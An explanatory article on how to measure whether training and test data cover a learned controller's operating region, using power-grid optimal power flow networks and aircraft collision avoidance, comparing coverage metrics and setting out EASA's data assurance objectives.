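# Measuring Whether Training Data Cover a Learned Controller's Operating Region

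## What does it mean for training data to cover an operating region?

A learned controller is a model, usually a neural network, that chooses or proposes settings for physical equipment. Instead of writing its rules, engineers fit the model to examples or train it by trial and error, which produces a large set of numbers that nobody can read as a list of instructions. A reviewer cannot check these numbers branch by branch, as they could a conventional control program. Much of the safety argument therefore has to rest on the developer's claim that the training and test data include the conditions the equipment will meet. This property of the data is usually called coverage.

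Power grids are a good example for defining coverage because engineers can calculate whether any proposed setting would keep the grid within its limits.

### A network that proposes generator settings

A grid operator must repeatedly decide throughout the day how much each power station should produce. Optimal power flow (OPF) is the calculation that finds the cheapest settings within the grid's limits, but it can be slow. *DeepOPF* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an operator who needs solutions for 1,000 demand forecasts. At one second each, they take more than ten minutes to compute, and by then wind and solar output may have changed.

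Researchers therefore train networks to imitate the solver. In the basic design that Liu, He and colleagues (2026) test in *ML-OPF-Bench*, the network receives the demand at every load and returns a power output for every generator but one, plus a voltage for each generator. A conventional calculation then works out the rest, including the output of the remaining generator, which makes up any shortfall. One of their grids is the IEEE 118-bus system, a standard research case with 54 generators, 99 loads and 186 lines, which connect at nodes called buses. They trained on 10,000 of 12,000 random load patterns, each with a solved OPF.

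An operating point is one complete state of such a grid: every load, generator output, voltage and line status at one moment. Only part of this state has to be specified, because the rest can be calculated. *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2026) describes each bus by four quantities: the size and angle of its voltage, and its net active and reactive power (active power does the work, while reactive power supports the voltage). Two of the four are known in advance, and the power flow calculation finds the other two so that power balances at every bus. The operating region is the set of operating points at which the controller should work, for instance "every load between 60% and 100% of its nominal value, with at most one line out of service".

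A contingency is the loss of a grid component, such as a line. When a line fails, its power shifts at once to the remaining lines. Engineers write N-1 for one loss and N-k for k losses together. A grid is N-1 secure at an operating point if no single loss would push anything else past its limits. Thams, Venzke and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Database Generation for Data-driven Security Assessment of Power Systems*, call the surface that divides secure operating points from insecure ones the security boundary. Two points a few megawatts apart can lie on opposite sides of it.

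Real grids rarely operate near that surface, let alone beyond it. Thams and colleagues note that historical records therefore often lack the insecure states a model needs to learn from. Developers fill the gap with simulation, so someone has to decide what to simulate.

### Why a gap in the data is hard to notice

Machine-learning researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it comes from conditions that differ from those behind the training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) studies the common formal version, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same. In the grid example above, that relation can change too. The network receives only demand, so if a line trips, the same demand has a different correct answer, and inspecting the network's input would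 not reveal the change.

Sanghi and colleagues list renewable generation, extreme weather and data centre loads as sources of new conditions. Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, adds the controller itself. Because it acts differently from the human operators before it, it moves the grid to operating points that the old records do not contain.

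In such a state the network still returns an answer that looks normal, because it computes the answer the same way it does inside the training range. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exactness at Inference* that a network built from the common ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged) is made of straight pieces, and the outermost piece continues beyond the last training point. They train networks on the curve x² between −3 and 3. Near the right-hand edge the slope is about 6, so a ReLU network's output beyond it follows roughly 6x − 9. At x = 6 that gives 27, while the true value is 36.

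The design of a grid network can hide the problem further. In DeepOPF, the final layer produces a fraction s between 0 and 1, and the generator's setting is its minimum plus s times the distance to its maximum. For a generator with limits of 50 and 200 MW, s = 0.8 gives 170 MW. Inputs from a heat wave, a broken meter or a different grid would still yield a setting between 50 and 200 MW. This design usefully rules out impossible settings, but it also removes an obvious warning sign. Trouble would show up only in quantities that the network does not output, such as the flow on a line, and only if someone runs the power flow.

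Kang and colleagues found that, across eight image and text datasets, model outputs tended to drift towards a constant as inputs moved away from the training data. This constant was close to the best single answer a model could give without using the input. They suggest choosing the training objective so that this default is cautious. Without that step, Rocha and colleagues consider the drift in some respect more dangerous than a wild answer, because a plausible mid-range value raises less suspicion. It is a guess that neural networks used on power grids behave the same way, but if they do, an average dispatch in an hour of record demand could easily pass a quick check. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) also warns that grid controllers trained by trial and error may take confident but unsafe actions in conditions absent from training.

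Adding a separate estimate of uncertainty may help, but that estimate can also be wrong. One method uses disagreement among a group of networks as a sign of doubt. On one synthetic problem, Rocha and colleagues found that such groups made confident errors on inputs far from the data.

### Did the training reach it, or did the tests?

"The data cover this condition" can mean that the condition appears in the training data or that it appears in the tests. Suppose the condition is that one particular line on the 118-bus grid is out of service while demand is near its peak. If it appears only in the training data, the controller may handle it well, but no test has confirmed this. If it appears only in the tests, a pass is evidence that the controller generalises at least that far, and a failure identifies data to collect next. Once the developer adds the failed case to the training data, that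 case no longer tests how the controller handles unfamiliar conditions, so the developer needs new tests.

Researchers often blur the distinction by drawing training and test data from the same source. Pan and colleagues sample training and test loads uniformly from the same range, and Liu and colleagues, in their basic comparison, split one pool of samples. A good score then shows that the network works on conditions like those in its training data, but any condition that the sampling missed is missing from both sets. *EvEMTBench* (2026), a benchmark for the protection equipment that detects faults on a grid, notes that strong results on matched data do not establish that a model will behave the same way on another grid or in other operating conditions. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, one network's prediction error rose from 0.306% on matched tests to 87.063% on a heavily loaded version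 of the same grid.

### Three places to count

A coverage score measures how much of a defined set of targets the data have reached. The targets can be in the inputs, the physical outcomes or inside the network.

Counting inputs means listing the variables that describe the conditions (loads, wind, line statuses), dividing each variable's range into bins, and recording which bins or combinations of bins contain data. Regulators' two main terms, completeness and representativeness, both fall under this approach. Completeness is whether the data span the specified values and their combinations, and representativeness is whether the data follow the distribution expected in operation.

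One way to measure coverage is to count the distinct outcomes on the grid, such as active sets. An active set is the list of limits that the cheapest solution reaches. In the training data for their full alternating-current model, Liu and colleagues counted 5 distinct active sets on the 118-bus grid and 2,372 on a 300-bus grid, considering only limits on generators' active power. By this measure, 10,000 load patterns on the smaller grid produced only five outcomes, while each outcome on the larger grid had about four samples on average. Outcomes are closer than inputs to what an operator cares about, but nobody knows in advance how many exist, so 100% coverage is hard to define.

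Coverage can be counted inside the network by recording which neurons the data activate, as neuron coverage and related measures do. The total possible count is known exactly, and the method requires no knowledge of power grids. Experiments must determine whether a count that ignores the grid can be used to assess the grid's safety.

### Why nobody can cover everything

The 118-bus grid has 186 lines, hence 186 single outages. The number of pairs is 186 × 185 / 2 = 17,205, and the number of triples is 1,055,240. Each goes together with every load pattern. Liu and colleagues measured about 11 milliseconds for one network output and one power flow on this grid, which gives a rough idea of the cost with 10,000 load patterns on a single processor:

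| Lines out at once | Combinations | Cases with 10,000 load patterns | Time at 11 ms per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 186 | 1.86 million | 5.7 hours |
| 2 | 17,205 | 172 million | 22 days |
| 3 | 1,055,240 | 10.6 billion | 3.7 years |

These numbers are large, but with enough processors a developer could run every row for this small grid. Running "every load pattern" is infeasible, though, and 10,000 samples are a very sparse substitute. Dividing each of just 20 variables into ten bins gives 10^20 cells. Ten thousand samples can reach at most one cell in 10^16, and a computer that solved a million cases a second would need about three million years to solve one case per cell. The grid has 99 loads, and even splitting each into only high and low gives 2^99, or roughly 6 × 10^29, combinations.

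Thams and colleagues reach similar figures by counting combinations of generator settings. With settings in steps of 1 MW, a 14-bus grid with five generators has about 2.5 million possible combinations for a single load profile. They put the number at 7 × 10^29 for a 162-bus grid.

Such counts overstate the difficulty somewhat. Loads rise and fall together, so most of the 10^20 cells represent combinations that will never occur, and a controller does not need a training example from every cell to behave well across them. But a coverage score also depends heavily on the choice of variables and bins. Two bins on each of five variables make 32 cells, and 10,000 well-spread samples would fill all of them. The developer could then report 100% coverage for the same power grid that scores practically zero on the finer count.

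In practice, researchers draw outages from a shortlist of components. *Loop-OPF* (2026), a method for finding generator settings when components are out, uses 32 candidate lines and 32 candidate generators in each of its four grids. The largest grid has 9,241 buses and needs at least 9,240 lines to connect them, so the 32 candidate lines are under 0.4% of its lines.

### What would make a coverage claim count

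No data set covers every situation, so a developer who offers a coverage score as evidence of safety is asking others to accept a sample. The score is good evidence only if three things are true.

The developer must have varied the right variables, because a score measures only what its definition includes. If the data vary loads but never remove a line, every load bin may be full, yet the score will not reflect the missing outages. Choosing the variables requires engineering judgement about the grid, and collecting more samples of the same kind cannot replace that judgement.

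The controller's error must also be small between samples. If straight pieces are drawn through samples of a smooth curve spaced h apart, Rocha and colleagues bound the error at h²/8 times the largest second derivative, so halving the spacing cuts the bound to a quarter. With d variables, halving the bound multiplies the number of pieces by 2^(d/2), which is 1,024 for 20 variables and around 8 × 10^14 for 99. The formula also assumes smoothness, but the cheapest generator settings can change direction abruptly where a new limit starts to bind. In addition, a trained network may not follow the straight line between its samples. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) describes 100 networks, trained with different random seeds, that all predict well at two training points but give different answers in between.

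Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, trained a network for the 118-bus grid on 40,000 load patterns, with loads between 60% and 100% of nominal, and tested it on 5,000 more. No proposed generator output broke its limit in any of the 5,000 tests, to two decimal places. The researchers then used verification software to compute an upper bound on the worst violation anywhere in that range of loads, including between samples. The bound was 6.06 per unit, or about 606 MW on the customary 100 MVA base, for a grid whose nominal load is 4,242 MW. The search had a time limit, and the bound may be far above the true worst violation, which could be anywhere from zero to 606 MW. So a serious violation could exist between samples despite the clean test result, but the bound does not prove that one does. An operator could clamp generator outputs to their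 limits, as Giraud and colleagues point out, but there is no such fix for voltages and line flows.

Finally, the score is useful only if higher-scoring test suites expose more of the controller's faults than lower-scoring suites of the same size. The suites must be the same size because larger ones tend to score higher and find more faults, whatever the score measures. A developer can check the score by taking a controller with known faults, building many suites of the same size with different scores, and counting the faults each one finds.

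## How can coverage of an input space be measured?

A controller's input space is the set of all combinations of values its input variables can take. Several methods measure how much of this space a data set covers. Most of them, like the bin counts above, depend heavily on a setting the developer chooses.

### Occupied bins

The simplest method is to divide each input into bins and calculate the share of cells (combinations of bins) that contain at least one sample. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, applied it to VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system that advises a pilot to climb or descend. (The ODD, or operational design domain, is the written specification of an operating region.) The system has five inputs: the relative altitude, the vertical rates of the two aircraft, the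 seconds until they are closest, and the previous advice. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins respectively gives 55,296,000 cells. The 1.97 million rows of simulation data could fill at most 3.6% of them.

The researchers reduced the number of cells in two steps. First, they gave the other aircraft's vertical rate and the previous advice a single bin each, because the other aircraft always flew level in their simulations and they judged the previous advice irrelevant to the geometry of an encounter. That left 192,000 cells, of which the data filled 6,455, or 3.36%. They then removed cells they considered harmless. For example, an aircraft that climbs at no more than 3,200 feet per minute cannot get within 100 feet of one more than 633 feet above it in ten seconds. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart. The data filled 2,001 of the remaining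 76,416 cells, or 2.62%, so over two thirds of the cells filled earlier were ones the researchers considered harmless.

This method also produces a list of empty cells to simulate next, which may be more useful than the score. But a single sample fills a cell, however badly the controller performs there. Stefani and colleagues stress that a filled cell shows only that someone tested the region. Removing cells can also hide failures. Two aircraft that are moving apart stay safe only if the controller does not send one back towards the other, and tests should check for that mistake. Similarly, if the network fails only after one piece of previous advice, a count that leaves out previous advice will not reveal the failure.

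Coverage scores are much higher when developers count one variable at a time. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, did this with simulation data from the same line of experiments, using slightly different ranges. The data filled 89.65% of the altitude bins, 64.35% of the bins for the aircraft's own vertical rate and 100% of the time bins. Neither way of counting shows whether the data have the right proportions. Developers check this with comparisons such as the chi-squared test, Kullback-Leibler divergence or Cramér's V.

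### Pairs and triples of values

Combinatorial coverage is a compromise between counting each variable's values separately and counting combinations of all the variables. The developer gives each variable a few possible values and picks a small number t. A t-way combination is a choice of values for any t of the variables. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) defines t-way coverage as the number of distinct t-way combinations in the data divided by the number of valid ones.

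An input space with 20 parameters of 5 values each has about 9.5 × 10^13 full combinations but only 4,750 value pairs, because there are 190 pairs of parameters and 25 value pairs for each. Every test contains 190 value pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can include all 4,750.

| t | Combinations to cover | Tests needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,750 | 25 |
| 3 | 142,500 | 125 |
| 4 | 3,028,125 | 625 |
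| 6 | 605,625,000 | 15,625 |
| 20 | 9.5 × 10^13 | 9.5 × 10^13 |

The last column is 5^t, because any t parameters have 5^t combinations and a test can include only one of them.

Suppose a developer covers every pair with 50 tests. Each test contains 1,140 triples, so the suite includes at most 57,000 of the 142,500 triples and misses at least 60%. If a grid controller fails only when one line is out, wind is low and demand in one city is high, the suite will test each pair of these conditions but may never test all three together.

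The argument for stopping at a small t is based on failures in ordinary software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2016) reports that one or two parameters cause most software failures, and three or more cause progressively fewer. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) attribute roughly 40% of the failures in one web server to a single value, such as an overlong file name, and had not yet seen a failure that needed seven values together. NIST therefore considers tests of all 4-way to 6-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", within reason, but warns that they may not find every defect.

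This probably does not carry over to power grids. An ordinary program often fails because a few conditions lead it into a faulty branch. The flow on a power line depends on many loads and generator outputs added together, so an overload may occur only when ten loads are high at once, even though any two being high would be harmless.

Some evidence comes from image classification. Cody and colleagues trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its position in a compressed representation of the images. They counted a rotated image as covered if every pair of its factor values appeared in the training data. At 30 degrees, the network correctly classified 76% of the covered images and 51% of the others, so images with new pairs were harder to classify.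 At 90 degrees, however, 6,848 of 10,000 images were still covered, and the network classified only 21% of these correctly.

The correlation between coverage and error disappeared in early experiments that left out the fourth factor, because the other three factors barely change when an image is rotated.

### The convex hull

The convex hull of a data set is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every sample. In two dimensions, if each sample were a pin on a board, the hull would be the area inside a rubber band stretched around the pins. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of samples. The coverage score is the share of the operating region that lies inside the hull.

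Only samples outside the current hull raise this score. Four samples at the corners of a rectangle score 100%, and adding a thousand more in the middle doesn't change the score. Both papers by Stefani and colleagues cite an evaluation by Hirschle and colleagues (2024) for this weakness. For a power grid, the hull can also contain impossible states. If some samples have a line in service and others have it out, the points between them have the line partly in service.

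A more basic problem with the hull is that, when there are many variables, new points may almost never fall inside it. Researchers often call a prediction inside the hull interpolation and one outside it extrapolation, and expect interpolation to be safer. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, almost every prediction is extrapolation. They cite a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies inside the hull of N earlier ones goes to zero if N stays below 2^(d/2)/d. For the 99 loads of the 118-bus grid, that threshold is about 8 × 10^12 samples. It is only a rough guide, because the theorem describes a limit and a range of loads is a box rather than a ball, but a data set of 10,000 load patterns is far below it.

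*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that the volume of a high-dimensional shape concentrates near its boundary. If 99 loads vary independently, only 0.9^99, or 0.003%, of the possible patterns have every load in the middle 90% of its range. Almost every pattern therefore has at least one load near the edge of its range.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They randomly picked a few of the 512 features that a trained image network computes and checked how many ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. The share was 90% with 10 features, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. They found that the effect depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. If a developer scales all 99 loads by one common factor, the samples lie on a line, and nearly every new sample scaled the same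 way will be inside the hull.

Since image networks do well on test images outside the hull, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside it does not indicate good performance. Bonnasse-Gahot disputes part of this in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022). He found that in the last hidden layer of typical networks, most test samples lay inside the hull of the training samples. But he agrees that the hull is the wrong criterion, and found that closeness to the training data tracks accuracy better. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) similarly reports that test images in one standard data set lie outside the hull but not far from it. So if a grid developer with 99 independent loads reports that the test points lie outside the training hull, that alone is no cause for alarm. It would be much more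 useful to know how far away they are.

### Distance and density

One way to turn distance into a score is to draw a sphere of fixed radius around every sample, add up the volumes and divide by the volume of the region. Unlike the hull, this score rises when samples fill interior holes. But the simple sum counts overlaps more than once and includes the parts of spheres that lie outside the region, so the score can exceed one. Stefani and colleagues also note that the score is sensitive to the radius.

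That sensitivity gets worse with more variables. In 20 dimensions, the largest ball that fits inside a cube fills only about 2.5 × 10^-8 of it, so even 10,000 such balls could fill no more than 0.025%. Balls with a somewhat larger radius extend outside the cube, and a single ball with a large enough radius contains the whole cube. A developer would probably struggle to justify any particular radius between these extremes.

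A developer can measure the distance from a point to its nearest sample without choosing a radius. For a whole region, the developer can report the largest such distance, the size of the worst gap. The largest distance is useful because the error bound that Rocha and colleagues give for straight pieces grows with the square of the spacing between samples.

Distance depends on units, though, so someone has to decide whether a voltage difference of 0.05 counts as much as a load difference of 50 MW. Two points that are close together may also behave differently, since the security boundary may run between them. And with 99 independent loads, distances hardly vary. The nearest of 10,000 random patterns is typically still about three quarters as far away as the average one.

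Kernel density estimation replaces each hard-edged sphere with a smooth bump that is highest at the sample and falls with distance. The average of the bumps at a point is the estimated density of data there, and a developer can search for points where it is low. Hirschle and colleagues proposed such a measure. Stefani and colleagues describe it as promising for larger problems because it scales better than the hull and shows where the data are thin.

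The width of the bumps matters as much as the radius of the spheres. Wide bumps make a hole between two clusters look well filled, while narrow ones make almost everything away from a sample look empty. Low density may also be correct, because record demand is rare in operation and will be rare in representative data. Whether the developer needs more samples there depends on the consequences of a mistake, which the density estimate does not include. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, try to avoid the problem of too many dimensions by counting bins in a learned feature space.

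### Covering the domain and covering the records

Developers of automated vehicles start with recorded traffic rather than samples from a box. They search the recordings for scenarios, such as another car cutting in, and build tests from them. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) point out that gaps can arise at two stages. Their Type I coverage measures how well the collected scenarios cover the operational design domain, while Type II measures how well those scenarios cover the recorded data.

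They tested both on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, from which they extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. For Type I, they attached 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left", and counted how many scenarios in each category carried each tag. Each of the 180 combinations of category and tag counts fully once it has n scenarios and partially below that. With n = 10, the score was 100%. With n = 100, it falls to about 96.6%, going by their counts, because some combinations are rare. For example, only 12 of the scenarios in which the vehicle changes lane with another behind it include a vehicle changing lane to the right. None of the 18 tags describes weather, light or road layout, so the score does not measure whether the data include rain, for example.

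For Type II coverage, de Gelder and colleagues measured the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario, which was about 75%. In the rest, no other vehicle was doing anything on their list. Adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise the score to 100% without any new data. They warn that a category as vague as "driving on motorway" can have the same effect, and that falsely detected scenarios also raise the score. Adding many specific categories makes high Type I coverage harder to reach, because some of them are rare.

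The distinction would also be useful for power grids. A developer might simulate every outage in a catalogue, yet last year's operating records might include many hours that match nothing in the catalogue.

In *What Did I Learn?* (2025), Braat, Buermann and colleagues adapted Type I coverage to training data. They represented each half-second snapshot in nuPlan, a large driving data set, as a graph of lanes, crossings and vehicles, and searched the graphs for nine patterns, such as approaching an intersection or having a vehicle ahead. Each combination of patterns is a context. A context that occurs c times scores c/n, capped at 1, where n is the number of occurrences the developer considers sufficient. The Singapore data contained 116,838 snapshots on straight roads but only 287 on roundabouts. Another 5,457 matched no pattern; the researchers' example appears to show a car park.

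Braat and colleagues then trained a network that plans a vehicle's path on the Singapore data and tested it in Boston. For each scene, they multiplied coverage by one minus a complexity score, so that complicated scenes need more examples, and compared this adjusted score with the planner's errors. Errors tended to be lower where the adjusted score was higher, but the correlations were weak (−0.087 to −0.103), accounting for about 1% of the variation in the errors. They note that a planner can succeed in an unfamiliar scene and that their nine patterns may leave out things that matter. The adjusted score may still help a developer decide what data to collect next, but it is a poor predictor of whether the planner will fail in a particular scene.

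### Estimating what nobody has seen

The Good-Turing estimate can be computed from the data alone, whereas all the measures above require a list or map of what could be covered. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. It estimates the probability that the next run will belong to a class not yet seen, and it equals the number of classes that appeared exactly once divided by the number of runs. If 40 scenario classes appeared exactly once in 10,000 independent runs, the estimate is 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

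This works because each run can be compared with the other 9,999 to see whether its class is new. The class is new for exactly 40 of the 10,000 runs, or 0.4%, and the next run should have about the same chance of belonging to a new class. If another 20 classes appeared exactly twice, the estimate's standard error is √(40 + 2 × 20)/10,000, or about 0.09 percentage points, so the true value is probably between 0.2% and 0.6%.

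If each run stands for a random hour of operation, 0.4% is about 35 hours a year. The estimate doesn't measure what happens in those hours or the number of unseen classes.

It also relies on assumptions that are easy to break:

- The runs must be independent. Half-second snapshots of traffic are not, because a single pass through a rare junction may produce ten of them. The junction then no longer counts as a class that appeared once, and the estimate comes out too low.
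- The runs must come from the distribution expected in operation, and that distribution must stay the same. If a grid simulator never removes more than one line, the 0.4% excludes every double outage.
- The developer must fix the classes before counting and assign every run to exactly one. Merging the 40 rare classes into one called "other" would bring the estimate down to zero.

In a power grid, the active sets that Liu and colleagues count could serve as classes, because the OPF solution determines them and a developer cannot easily merge them afterward.

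### One data set, several scores

Suppose a grid controller has two inputs, demand and wind output, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer simulates the four extremes, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and adds four records from days when demand and wind happened to rise together: (0.3, 0.3), (0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.7). These eight samples get the following scores:

| Measure | Setting | Score |
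|---|---|---|
| Bins, one variable at a time | 4 per variable | 100% |
| Joint bins | 2 × 2 | 100% |
| Joint bins | 4 × 4 | 37.5% |
| Convex hull | none | 100% |
| Sum of circle areas | radius 0.1 | 25% |
| Sum of circle areas | radius 0.2 | 101% |
| Area inside at least one circle | radius 0.2 | 46% |

With only two variables, joint bin coverage is the same as pairwise coverage. The Good-Turing formula does not apply here because the developer chose the extremes deliberately. It would give 50% for the 4 × 4 grid, since four cells each contain exactly one of the eight samples.

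The largest distance to the nearest sample is 0.41. It occurs, among other places, at a demand of 0.59 with no wind, an ordinary calm day. A density estimate also finds this gap, but how serious the gap looks depends on the width of the bumps. At a width of 0.1, the density midway between the samples at 0.3 and 0.4 is about 3,600 times that in the gap, while at a width of 0.2 it is only about six times. Adding a ninth sample in the gap raises the 4 × 4 score to 44% and leaves the three scores of 100% unchanged.

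## What must developers show a certifier about their data?

The eight samples above score from 25% to 101%, so a certifier who asks only for "high coverage" will learn very little. Aviation has the most developed account of what to ask for instead. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and their equipment, set out its expectations in March 2024 in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper is nonbinding guidance for systems that assist a person or act under a person's oversight.

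### EASA's objectives for data

EASA first expects the developer to write an operational design domain for the learned component itself. This domain lists the operating parameters and their ranges, and the range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. Subject experts then review the list. Four numbered objectives deal with whether the data match this domain. EASA has no authority over power grids, so the last column below is only an illustration.

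| Objective | What the developer must do | What it could mean for a grid controller |
|---|---|---|
| DA-04 | Write down what the data must be like, including their origin, accuracy, completeness, representativeness and the separation of training and test data | Require loads from 60% to 100% of nominal, every single line outage, and the proportions found in five years of records |
| DM-07 | Check the data against these requirements throughout collection and preparation | Count the samples in each bin and compare the loads with the records |
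| DM-08 | Check again at the end that the domain is appropriate and that the test data cover all of it | Confirm that the tests include every listed outage and that the list still fits the grid |
| LM-16 | Confirm that testing of the trained model is complete, including its performance across all pairs of domain parameters | Test each load level with each outage, each wind level with each outage, and so on |

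To show that the data are complete, EASA suggests dividing the domain into cells and counting the data points in each. To show that they are representative, it suggests standard statistical tests, and it wants developers to set requirements for the method before choosing one, so that they don't pick one that happens to justify the data they have.

EASA does not say how high any score must be. DM-08 calls only for the "necessary level" of completeness and representativeness, and EASA accepts that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work, case by case. Similarly, LM-16 doesn't specify how finely to divide each parameter.

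EASA also prefers test data from real operation, supplemented by synthetic data. For surrogate models, which imitate a slower, trusted calculation, it allows all the test data to come from an accurate simulation. This exception would probably also cover a network that imitates an optimal power flow solver. But any mistake in the simulation, such as a wrong line capacity, would then be in both the training and the test data.

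### Rules and standards still in draft

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 and incorporate the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities listed the first notice but no second notice or adopted rule (EASA, 2026).

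EASA has drafted a third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August 2026. The draft adds reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error (EASA, 2026). The 2024 issue deals with models that learn from a fixed data set, but a controller that learns by trial and error generates much of its own data, so its developer can't simply collect a representative set before training starts.

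The industry standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are preparing it together as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, their joint committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The web page of the EUROCAE working group responsible, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A supporting report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

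### Choosing a target

To check representativeness, a developer needs a target distribution, which is the proportion in which each value should occur. In *Coverage-Driven Verification*, Stefani and colleagues propose four sources for it, in order of preference: real operational data, data from a representative reference simulation, an assumption with a physical justification, and expert knowledge or an existing standard. A parameter with none of these counts as undefined and needs more investigation. The developer also records the reason for each choice.

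They tried this on two experimental aircraft collision avoidance systems, the vertical one described earlier and a horizontal one that advises turns. They had no operational data, so they set the targets by expert judgement. For example, they assumed an aircraft's vertical rate follows a normal distribution, because aircraft fly near level more often than they climb or descend steeply.

For the horizontal system, the time until the aircraft are closest was assumed to be uniformly distributed, because a simulator that records at a fixed rate from 55 seconds down to zero produces each value about equally often. That reasoning is sound, but it makes the check nearly circular, since a good match mainly confirms that the simulator recorded at a fixed rate and provides little evidence about real encounters.

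### Why a standard test rejects good data

The usual way to compare data with a target is the chi-squared test. The developer divides the range into bins. For each bin, the developer squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides the result by the expected count. If the sum over all bins exceeds a cutoff, the data fail the test.

An earlier report by EASA and Collins Aerospace, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023), used this test on a model that predicts the remaining life of a component. As Stefani and colleagues describe it, the ForMuLA team compared the durations of different phases of flight with normal distributions. They found that the test could reject data that looked like a good match. Changing the significance level could change the result, but that change needed its own justification. Small samples and nearly empty bins also made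 the test less reliable.

Very large data sets have the opposite problem, because they can fail the test over tiny deviations. Suppose each of ten bins should contain 10% of the data, but five contain 10.1% and the other five 9.9%. The chi-squared total is 0.0001 times the number of samples. With 10,000 samples, the total is 1, which is below the usual cutoff of 16.9, so the data pass. With the 1.97 million rows that Stefani and colleagues had for each system, the total is 197, so the same proportions fail.

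In their study, even the vertical system's time to closest approach failed the test for every number of bins they tried, although its distribution was almost perfectly uniform. The test also assumes independent samples, but the rows are successive moments from the same simulated encounters, which probably made the results look even more significant than they should.

### Two replacements and their thresholds

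Stefani and colleagues replace the test with two measures of how large the mismatch is. They define Cramér's V as the square root of the chi-squared total divided by the number of samples. In the ten-bin example, V is 0.01 for both sample sizes.

The other measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is a bin's target share and Q its actual share, the divergence is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all bins. It is zero for a perfect match and rises steeply when a bin that should hold data has almost none. An empty bin would make it infinite, so the researchers give each empty bin a share of one in a million.

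That substitute value can change the result. If one of 100 equal bins is empty and the rest share the data evenly, the divergence is 0.08. With a substitute of one in a billion, it would be 0.15, which moves the data down a grade on their scale:

| Grade | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
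| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 and above | 0.40 and above |

The researchers adapted these thresholds from general statistical conventions, and EASA has not endorsed them. The study also did not measure how well the collision avoidance networks performed, so it gives no evidence that a controller with a divergence of 0.04 is safer than one with 0.4.

To pass, a parameter must have data in every bin and score "good" or better on both measures. These are the reported results:

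| System | Parameter | Target | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Relative altitude | Normal | 1.0382 | 0.1682 |
| Vertical | Own vertical rate | Normal | 1.5507 | 0.2357 |
| Vertical | Time to closest approach | Uniform | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| Horizontal | Distance to other aircraft | Uniform | 0.0236 | 0.0212 |
| Horizontal | Bearing | Uniform | 1.1164 | 0.2782 |
| Horizontal | Relative heading | Uniform | 1.1599 | 0.5563 |
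| Horizontal | Other aircraft's speed | Uniform | 0.0444 | 0.0202 |
| Horizontal | Time to closest approach | Uniform | 0.0019 | 0.0060 |

Four of the eight parameters pass, and the other four fail because they have empty bins. For relative altitude, most samples lie within 500 feet of zero, while the target spreads them over 2,800 feet in each direction. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that realistic encounters concentrate at small altitude differences, so the problem may be the target. A target based on real traffic could give the same data a better score.

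The reported values of V also seem to be wrong. For distance to the other aircraft, the researchers used 100 bins and a uniform target. By their formula, a V of 0.0212 would mean that every bin is within about 21% of its expected count. The KL divergence could then be at most about 0.0003, but they report 0.0236. The numbers are consistent if the calculation also divided the chi-squared total by the number of bins minus one, which makes V about ten times smaller. Without that division, V would be about 0.21 for distance, which is only "moderate" and no longer passes, and about 1.67 for altitude, which clearly fails. The two measures would then no longer appear to conflict on altitude.

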